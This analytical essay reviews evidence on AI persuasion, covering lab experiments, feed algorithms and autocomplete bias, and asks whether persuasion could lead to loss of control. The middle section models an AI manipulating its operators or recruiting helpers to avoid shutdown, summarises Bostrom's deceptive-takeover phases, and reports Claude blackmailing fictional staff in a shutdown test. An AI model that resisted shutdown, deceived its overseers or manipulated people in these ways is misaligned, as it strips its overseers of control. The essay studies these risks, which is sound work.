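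The result also makes it harder to predict what a superintelligence could do. If AI's advantage comes from giving people more text, their reading speed limits it, and 294 words already take most people more than a minute to read. A more capable system would then have to become more persuasive in other ways, such as choosing better claims, winning more trust or returning to the subject the next day, and nobody knows how much it could gain from any of these.

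### Actions, and how long changes last

People don't always act on a changed opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which conversations full of information, the kind that changes opinions best, did less to prompt political action.

They therefore tested behaviour with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, three times the fundraisers' 7 pence. However, the sums were very small and people had only just received them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the paper overstates this result, since it may tell us little about ordinary donations.

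In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

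Some changes in belief last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with about 2,000 Americans who believed it. (The paper reported 2,190 participants, but a September 2026 update to the study's public data gives 2,044 for the main analyses.) Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and Nieman Lab quotes the researchers as saying the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". Most participants still believed the theory, though, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

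One possible reason for the difference is that a conspiracy theory depends on particular claims, and someone who learns why a claim is false may remember it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments on both sides of housing policy. Persuasion that lasts can also mislead, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer work, also led by Costello, which found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

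### Choosing what people see

Maria's feed controlled how much content about crime she saw, without presenting any arguments about it. The closest real evidence comes from experiments on social media feeds, which have had mixed results and small effects.

Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. In these experiments, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, limited reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements.

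*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main results cover 4,965 people. The experiment found an effect on political views only among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

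Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of whom people follow. Those who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing without it. After the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This might also explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed before anyone turned it off.

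People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it did not extend to which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

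This experiment gives no evidence that X's algorithm was designed to make people conservative. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms that were designed with a social goal, mostly to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of the five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and another added reliable news on subjects the person already followed. A browser extension made these changes to people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

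Hostility fell by only 0.03 standard deviations on average. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has widened by only 0.6 degrees a year on average over the past few decades. The new feeds had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

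The extension did not work on phones, where participants kept seeing their usual feeds. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform using the same algorithms everywhere would have a larger effect. The algorithms also followed fixed rules and did not learn from how each person's opinions changed. A feed that did might have a larger effect, but the experiment does not show how much larger.

### Repetition, apparent consensus, trust and displacement

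Repeating a message can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to read and became more supportive of action, while those who viewed it unfavourably found them exhausting and became less supportive. A feed that only repeated a message would therefore turn some users against it. If it tracked which users were leaving early, it could stop repeating the message to them in time, or show it to them from a different source.

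People tend to take the popularity of a view as evidence for it, but the people who seem to hold it need not exist. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to create false impressions of public support. As the title says, labels did not make messages less persuasive. This makes sense for an argument, since its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it may not hold for a fake crowd. If Maria learned that 12 of the 15 members of her neighbourhood group were software, she would presumably care less about the group's opinion.

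Trust is harder to study because it takes time to develop. Everyone in the 2026 persuasion experiments talked to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so a trusted friend might be more persuasive than the AI they tested. By the same reasoning, an AI companion might be more persuasive than either after months of conversation. Kirk's four-week trial, described in the previous section, showed that people can become attached to a friendly chatbot, but attachment doesn't necessarily make them more willing to adopt its opinions.

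Displacement may be the simplest route, because it requires no message. X's algorithm showed people 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and about a fifth more from entertainment accounts. According to Gauthier and colleagues, studies that took people off Facebook entirely found some political effects, including a fall in polarisation in 2018. Those studies can't separate the effect of losing the posts from the effect of doing something else with the time. The two are also hard to separate for Maria, who misses choir whenever she spends a Thursday evening on the feed.

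### How small shifts could add up

No single video has to change Maria's mind. Suppose that each evening's viewing moves her attitude by $e$ points on a 100-point scale, and that a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next evening. After $n$ evenings the shift is

$$x_n = r\,x_{n-1} + e = e\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

which approaches $e/(1-r)$. With $e = 0.2$, an effect too small to notice on any one evening, it approaches 4 points if $r = 0.95$ but only 1 point if $r = 0.80$. At $r = 0.95$ it gets halfway there in two weeks. After a few months, each evening does little more than replace what has faded since the last one. If Maria stopped watching, half the shift would be gone in another two weeks.

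Nobody has measured $e$ for an evening of personalised videos. Experiments have measured the effect of a whole conversation or of several weeks with a different feed, but neither can be converted into an effect per evening.

The evidence on $r$ is better, although it comes from one-off conversations. If 40 per cent of a shift survives for 30 days and it fades at a constant rate, then $r$ is about 0.97 a day, and an $e$ of 0.2 adds up to nearly 7 points. In the later follow-up, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect survived after a typical gap of ten months, which implies an $r$ of about 0.994 and a limit of around 31 points. At the first month's rate of fading, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The two figures come from different experiments, but together they suggest that most of a shift fades quickly and a small part fades slowly, and that small part could matter most over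 a long period.

These sums also assume that the hundredth evening has as much effect as the first. It probably has less, since Maria will have heard most of the arguments by then and may be tired of them. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect in their experiment had levelled off by the end of the six months. If so, they measured the limit $e/(1-r)$ directly, at roughly 1.5 degrees for their feeds, though on a different scale and for content that nobody had optimised to persuade a particular person. That is a small effect, and it is the closest available figure for what months of gentle steering can do.

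### Little sign of it outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's influence on politics after the November 2026 American midterm elections and found almost nothing. This is surprising if AI can out-argue world champion debaters, because its influence should then be visible by now.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, but they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion had worked, the polls would have underestimated Republicans instead. This part of the case is fairly weak, because AI-generated advertisements have none of the advantages of a conversation, and so many things affect an election that a modest effect might not show in the result.

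The figures on text messages are more informative because they concern chatbots that actually contacted voters. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by 10 points, as people do in experiments, the average shift among the 100,000 would be 0.17 points.

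Covert operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they convinced anyone. The operations people have discovered were ineffective. More successful ones might be harder to discover, but that possibility isn't evidence that any exist.

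Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Researchers pay participants to attend to long, dense conversations, and people who agree to take part may not hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes the same point in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

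Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He places present AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. He is uncertain about this, partly because ethical rules stop researchers from testing the most manipulative methods. In an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, AI accounts lied about who they were and apparently changed minds far more often than most human users do.

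Another reason for scepticism is that political content may not reach most people often enough to change their views. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news, which would make lasting changes in public opinion difficult however good the arguments are. They are more concerned about governments building their preferred accounts of events into AI models.

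Together, these findings are good evidence that present systems do not sway large numbers of people by sending them messages. But Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AIs that control what a platform recommends, like the one behind Maria's feed.

### Would compulsive content remove the obstacle?

Addictive content would remove part of the difficulty of reaching someone. Maria opens the feed herself every evening, so she doesn't have to answer a text from a stranger. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that the influence of digital content depends on how many people see it as well as how persuasive each of them finds it.

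If one video in twenty serves to steer Maria and the rest only entertain her, she gets three minutes of steering an evening. That comes to about 18 hours a year, nearly 80 times the length of a typical conversation in the 2026 experiments. She would also see it in small pieces, so it would take little effort on any one evening.

But those 18 hours are not equivalent to 80 conversations. People in the experiments read arguments, replied to them and could ask questions, while Maria is tired and only half watches. The method that worked best, giving many facts about one subject in quick succession, might also make her switch to another app. The 2025 experiments give a little evidence against this, because participants stayed for seven exchanges on average when they would have been paid the same for two. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study.

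Steering could therefore lose the system some of the attention it depends on, and the size of the loss probably depends on how hard the system pushes. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people used Facebook 22 seconds less a day and Reddit 12 seconds less, while their use of X rose by 19 seconds. Gentle steering seems to lose almost no attention, but it also achieved very little. No experiment has shown what happens to engagement when a feed pushes harder. A system with aims of its own could limit the loss by showing Maria garden videos whenever she seemed about to leave. A system rewarded only for engagement would have no reason to steer if doing so lost attention.

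Compulsive content is less effective against Simon's other obstacle, the opinions people already hold. On X, seven weeks of a different feed changed users' views on current issues but not their party loyalty. A person who spends more time with a feed may meet fewer people who contradict it, so any change in her opinions might fade more slowly, which would raise $r$ in the sum above. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. People who resent how much they watch might also come to distrust what they see.

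A feed like Maria's would probably work best on questions where people have no firm view. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. A council election suits this kind of influence better than a presidential one because few voters have strong feelings about the candidates. Someone who has spent the year seeing burglaries in their feed may need only a small push towards the candidate who talks about crime.

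## How influence over people could become loss of control

Unlike a feed rewarded only for engagement, an AI system with aims of its own might gain from a particular candidate winning a council election, even if nobody had ever rewarded it for holding anyone's attention. People own the computers it runs on, decide what it can access and can switch it off. It will probably achieve more of its aims, whatever they are, if those people leave it running.

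### Reasons to influence people

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an AI that wants only to be the best possible chess player. The AI can't play if somebody shuts it down, and it might play better with more computers, so it has a reason to care what people decide about both. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any other goal.

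Having a reason to influence people doesn't make it worth the risk. Suppose the operators will shut the system down with probability $p$, and influencing them would lower this to $p'$. But there is also a probability $d$ that someone discovers the attempt and shuts the system down for certain. Influence improves its chance of survival only if

$$(1-d)(1-p') > 1-p$$

If influencing its operators would cut the system's risk of shutdown from 30 to 10 per cent, it is worth trying as long as the chance of discovery is below about 22 per cent. If the operators are content and the risk is only 5 per cent, even influence that removed the risk entirely wouldn't be worth a 6 per cent chance of discovery. So a system of this kind would influence people mostly when it expected them to interfere and thought they wouldn't notice.

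Nobody knows whether future systems will have aims like this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He thinks the claim rests on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He still considers the danger real, because training is unpredictable and a model could acquire destructive aims for stranger reasons, such as imitating the rebellious AIs in science fiction.

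He also describes an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they would shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics object that such experiments practically invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may also invite it in ways nobody has noticed. Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but the experiment does show that current models can work out whom to pressure.

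### Social manipulation in Bostrom's account

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. With social manipulation, an AI could recruit human supporters, talk a gatekeeper into giving it internet access, or persuade governments and organisations to advance its goals.

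*Superintelligence 8* summarises the four phases of his takeover scenario. First, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Second, the AI does most of that work alone, and its intelligence increases very quickly. Third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping from human control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase, once people can no longer stop it. Influence over people matters most in the third phase, when the AI still depends on them.

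An AI with one of these abilities could use it to get the others. For example, a very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, while one that was good at making money could hire them using only ordinary persuasion. The scenario therefore depends less on superhuman persuasion, since an AI might never need to persuade anyone in an unusual way.

Bostrom's argument relies partly on an analogy with humans, whose slightly better minds let them dominate other animals, a claim the computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticised. Human power may come more from storing knowledge and passing it on than from individual intelligence. If so, a single brilliant AI would gain less than the analogy suggests. However, an AI can learn from most of what people have written and run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. Bostrom's definition of a superpower also assumes the ability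 in question. He explains what an AI could do if it were more persuasive than everybody else combined, but this isn't evidence that such persuasiveness is possible.

### Persuading a few people

The smallest plan would target the engineers or executives who make one particular decision, such as whether to skip a safety check. It might take one conversation or several months. Access might be easy, because these people already work with AI. Amodei says AI writes much of the code at Anthropic. In 2021 Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, described an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user also trusts it on questions he can't check, and lets it filter his news. An executive with an assistant like that would be open to influence every day.

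The manipulation would need to be very reliable, because a single person could expose it. Suppose each engineer the system approaches has a 10 per cent chance of helping, a 10 per cent chance of reporting it and an 80 per cent chance of doing neither. If it tries up to ten engineers in turn, there is about a 45 per cent chance that someone helps before anyone reports it, and the same chance that someone reports it first. The system could improve its odds by approaching the most sympathetic engineer first, or by making the request look like routine work. A company could greatly reduce those odds by requiring two people to approve the decision independently, which would cut a 10 per cent chance of agreement to 1 per cent.

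Powerful people already take advice from experts they can't fully check. Human advisers tend to exaggerate threats in their own field, and some have political biases, but democracies have survived this, partly because advisers disagree with each other. AI advisers might disagree less, since Amodei expects systems from different companies to share training methods that could fail in the same way, and perhaps to derive from a very small number of base models. A minister who consulted three AI assistants might then get the same bad advice from all of them.

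Addictive videos would be of little use in this plan. To get a signature from Maria's employer, a system would do better to write him a convincing report.

### A committed minority

A system could instead look for people willing to act on its behalf. They might campaign against restrictions on it, give it money, or copy its program to a computer that its developers don't control. The system would need access to a very large number of people, but it could fail with nearly all of them. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in 10,000 would take a serious risk for it, it would have 10,000 helpers.

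Attachment matters more here than argument, and it takes time to develop. Kirk's trial found signs of it after a month of short conversations with a friendly chatbot, but feeling sad to say goodbye to a chatbot is very different from breaking the law for it. The system would also have to find people who would do that without alarming the rest, and a request sent to thousands of people would be hard to keep secret.

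Even a loyal following might not be useful. Supporters quarrel, lose interest and attract opponents. They may be able to protest at a data centre, but they usually can't decide what runs there. A few supporters in the right jobs would be more useful than a large crowd, which leads back to the previous plan.

### The return of GPT-4o

In one real case, users' attachment to a model affected a developer's decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had grown attached to the old model, which had a people-pleasing manner, and they protested so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

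In January 2026 OpenAI explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). It then announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

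The 0.1 per cent figure may make GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, most weren't paying subscribers and may not have been able to choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1 per cent of 100 million people, for instance, would be 100,000. Many users wrote on Reddit about their grief, as ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reports, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

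The protest delayed but didn't prevent GPT-4o's retirement, by about six months, and had some influence on the character of later models. None of this is evidence that the model intended it. Users organised the protest themselves, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep subscribers happy, so users' attachment could keep the model available for longer even if it had no plan to bring that about.

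This suggests that attachment could spread without anyone intending it. If developers tend to keep the models that people would miss, and build the next ones to resemble them, over several generations they may select for models that people find hard to give up. Krueger and colleagues built the same kind of outer loop when they copied their most successful agents. One retirement and two successors are far too few to show that this is happening.

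### A distracted or divided public

The most ambitious plan would be to influence whole populations. A system might only need people to be too busy or too divided to restrict it, even if they didn't support it. It would need control over what millions of people see, probably for years. The plan could work even if it failed to influence many of them, and it wouldn't have to move everyone in the same direction.

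The evidence for this plan is the weakest. In the experiments on X and those by Stray and colleagues, changing people's feeds for weeks or months moved political attitudes only slightly, although those feeds didn't learn how to persuade each person. It also isn't obvious that division helps an AI. A deadlocked parliament can't pass new restrictions, but it can't repeal existing ones either. Angry voters might well blame the technology and demand stricter rules. Even if voters are divided, a few employees can still switch the system off without their approval.

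A government or company could find mass influence more useful than an independent AI would, because it already controls the computers and mainly needs people not to resist. Amodei fears that a much more capable system, built into people's daily lives, could essentially brainwash many or even most of them into any ideology over months or years. A ruler could use such a system to keep a population loyal under repression that would otherwise cause revolt. He adds that AI companies could do the same to their users, and that the public should watch for it. As evidence, he cites people who have developed delusions while talking to chatbots or who treat them as romantic partners.

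These cases show that chatbots can strongly affect some people, but not that anyone can choose the effect or produce it in most people. For example, someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot has chosen him as a prophet hasn't adopted the ideology of the company that made it.

### How far can we extrapolate?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared people facing a superintelligence to three-year-olds whom an adult can bribe with sweets. He also expects such a system to be able to talk people out of switching it off. The comparison is inexact because adults understand three-year-olds partly from having been that age and having watched other children grow up, while a superintelligence would have to learn about people from data.

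Data can reveal only a limited amount about one person. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a challenge in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for several thousand American families, such as a child's school grades or whether the family would be evicted. The teams had years of detailed survey data and could use any method they liked. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. If this is because lives depend heavily on chance, greater intelligence won't improve such predictions much.

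But a system can steer someone without predicting her whole life, because it can adjust as it goes. Maria's feed didn't have to predict in January that she would leave the choir. Adjusting helps less with her vote, which the feed may never observe. The surveys in the challenge also recorded far less about daily life than a feed or an assistant could.

There may also be less room to improve at persuasion than at chess or mathematics. Unlike the best move in a chess position, the best thing to say to someone depends on her mood, what her sister told her that morning and whether she suspects a trick. Barnes adds that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost from being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change our important decisions in a short conversation. Her argument is much weaker for a trusted companion, since people evolved to let friends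 and partners influence them.

Other persuaders would also compete for the same people. Maria hears from friends, newspapers, advertisers and perhaps several other AIs, and a rival could point out what her feed leaves out. Competition would be especially hard on a system with bizarre aims, because it is easier to win people over to comfort, status or their own group's cause than to filling the universe with paperclips. Such a system could get round this by promoting an appealing cause that also serves its own aims. For example, it might support a popular campaign for privacy because the campaign would also stop inspectors from reading its records.

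Defensive AI could warn people about manipulation or filter it out. Amodei thinks such defences will work only if they are about as capable as the attacker. He worries that whoever has the most capable AI could use it to build the next generation faster, and that defenders might never catch up. A capable filter could also manipulate the person it was meant to protect.

A superintelligent AI might benefit from influencing people slowly, because a change spread over 30 years would be much harder to notice than one spread over a single election campaign. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that discussions of AI risk concentrate on sudden takeovers and overlook how much a system that doesn't age could gain by waiting. But today's models are withdrawn much sooner than that. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing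 it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A model withdrawn that quickly could wait only if it expected its successors to share its aims, or had copied itself elsewhere.

Scale also helps the AI, because it can talk to millions of people at once and continue with only those it influences. Poor average results are therefore less reassuring than they seem. If a plan needs one helper in a particular building, the AI's average effect on the public is a poor guide to whether the plan will work. The plan could still fail because of the people the AI tried to persuade first.

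The most damaging objection seems to be that a superintelligence would have quicker routes to power. If it could break into a data centre's computers, it wouldn't need to spend a year making videos for a school secretary. If it wanted someone to carry a package or sign a lease, it could pay them. Amodei points out that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. Addictive personal content is slow, expensive and only loosely connected to the decisions that matter most to a system in danger of being shut down. It would make more sense as a minor part of a longer plan, or for a system that already ran a popular feed and could steer people with almost no extra effort.

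### Losing control without a plot

People could also lose control without any system planning it. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that this could happen without superintelligence. Political campaigns already test their messages, and algorithms already select what people read in their feeds. He expected AI to improve both, and to add chatbots that persuade people directly and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected these tools to get better before AI can do everything else, partly because language models make it easy to measure things like a person's ideology, and someone can then use those measurements to train a system to change it.

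Next, followers of ideologies adopt the tools, both to win converts and to make themselves more faithful. Larger movements have more money and data, so their tools improve faster. Even if two movements start out the same size, one that grows 10 per cent more in each round of recruitment will be about ten times as large as the other after 24 rounds. Kokotajlo expected a world with fewer and more rigid ideologies, though he later accepted that there might be just as many as before, each harder to leave. Such a society would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including how to control AI, and could become unable to act long before any AI took over.

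Kokotajlo called this speculation and thought the decline would probably be gradual and fairly small. He gave a 5 per cent chance that it was a more important problem than AI alignment.

Barnes, drawing on ideas from Carl Shulman, argues that persuasion takes time. Short messages from strangers have little effect, while friends and partners probably have a lot, but no campaign can befriend every voter. AI companions, tutors and assistants could remove that limit. Persuasion is also easy to train, because a developer can ask people whether they changed their minds. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. It is harder to train a system to be right than to be convincing, because checking whether an explanation is correct requires an expert.

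Barnes thought this could lead parents and governments, worried about other people's AIs, to keep children within systems that taught the approved view. Beliefs would spread according to who had the power to promote them, and groups would find it harder to cooperate or to change their minds. She gave a 30 per cent chance that an AI companion with roughly the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner would be possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. She put the chance at 15 per cent for a system that people would trust above all other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these numbers very made-up, and thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI with the wrong aims.

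A small decline in individual judgement can make a group's decisions much less reliable. Suppose 101 people at a town meeting vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If competition for their attention leaves them less informed and the 60 per cent falls to 52, the majority is right only about 66 per cent of the time. In a town of 10,001 voters the same fall would hardly matter, because independent mistakes would still largely cancel out. But adding voters doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, as can happen if every feed in town promotes burglary stories because they hold attention, and thousands of people come to overestimate how common burglary is.

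Amodei asks whether most people might end up "addicted" to AI in some way, or "puppeted" by systems that watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say next. Their lives might go well, but they would have little freedom and little to be proud of. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could do this kind of damage if it were extremely persuasive and wrong about a moral question. People might adopt its answer permanently, and no experiment would show them the mistake.

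One objection is that humanity has never been in control in this sense. Nobody chose to replace hunting and gathering with farming, or decided that large states and rigid social classes should follow. Printing and radio also changed what people believed, and societies adapted, though not always quickly or peacefully. AI might differ because it also influences the people who would have to object. A town can change its feeds if enough residents dislike their effects, but the feeds could reduce the number who do.

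## Why the person influenced may not notice

If a friend asked Maria in November why she had voted as she did, she would talk about burglaries and probably wouldn't mention her feed. She wouldn't be hiding anything. People often don't know what caused their choices. Her feed is an especially hard cause to spot because it changed her slowly, through true videos that she mostly enjoyed, and she now agrees with the result.

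### Guessing at one's own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of a choice, so they work out a plausible reason afterwards, much as an onlooker would.

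No single shopper could have observed the effect of position, though, because it shows up only across many shoppers. Someone who took the right-hand pair might have taken it wherever it lay. Self-reports can also overstate influence. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system changed them can make them more likely to agree that it did.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. In a later experiment by the same group, people defended political answers that the researchers had secretly altered,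 and their opinions were still closer to the altered answers a week later.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted people's views the other way.

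Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86 per cent supported the intended side. But only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had affected their argument.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The survey asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", but people can find a one-sided argument reasonable. The gap between 45 and 35 per cent could also come from one person in ten changing their answer, in which case most people who denied any influence would have been right.

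A newer study is harder to explain this way. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people. In the first, some people wrote about standardised testing with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. If each person affected moved by one point, almost half of those with the assistant must have been affected. Yet about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

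The shift appeared even among the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group, who read a list of the same arguments before writing, shifted less. So new information can't fully explain the shift, but the experiments don't show what else caused it. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may have come to mind more easily afterwards.

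In the second experiment, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers told some people before they started that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion to work. Nobody knows how long the shift lasts.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests why people feel so sure of themselves. Interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 sessions showed that reading and judging the AI's suggestions was a central part of the work, which left writers less room to come up with their own ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Maria has the same sort of control, since she can skip any video but doesn't decide which ones she is shown.

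### Small steps

Repeated contact with a slightly biased system can change people's own judgement. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Over 300 rounds, interacting with the AI made people's own judgements more biased.

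Maria would notice if she became much more afraid of crime overnight. A slow change is harder to notice because her idea of what is normal for her changes too. Suppose her fear rises by $d$ points a day, and her sense of how she usually feels closes a fraction $k$ of the remaining gap each day. The difference she could feel is

$$g_n = (1-k)\,g_{n-1} + d$$

which approaches $d/k$. With $d = 0.1$ and $k = 0.05$, it never exceeds 2 points. After 200 days her fear has risen by 20 points, which may be more than any feed can achieve, but she feels only 2 points more afraid than usual.

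The numbers are invented, but memory does seem to work roughly like this. In an experiment George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported in 1973, school students discussed busing to integrate schools. Each discussion included a persuasive student whom the researchers had briefed, and many of the others changed their minds. When they tried to recall their earlier opinions, they remembered them as close to their new ones. Their opinions changed within a single discussion, so someone can lose track of what she used to think even when the change is fast.

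### True videos, wrong conclusion

Every burglary in Maria's feed really happened, so checking the facts wouldn't help her. Her assumption about how the feed chooses its videos misleads her.

Suppose Maria starts out 20 per cent sure that burglary is rising, and each video of a break-in is 1.2 times as likely if burglary is rising as if it isn't. If the videos reached her at random, ten of them would multiply the odds by $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, and she should become 61 per cent sure. But a feed that selects for break-ins will find ten in any year, whether or not burglary is rising, so those ten videos should leave her 20 per cent sure. She can't tell from the videos themselves how the feed selected them.

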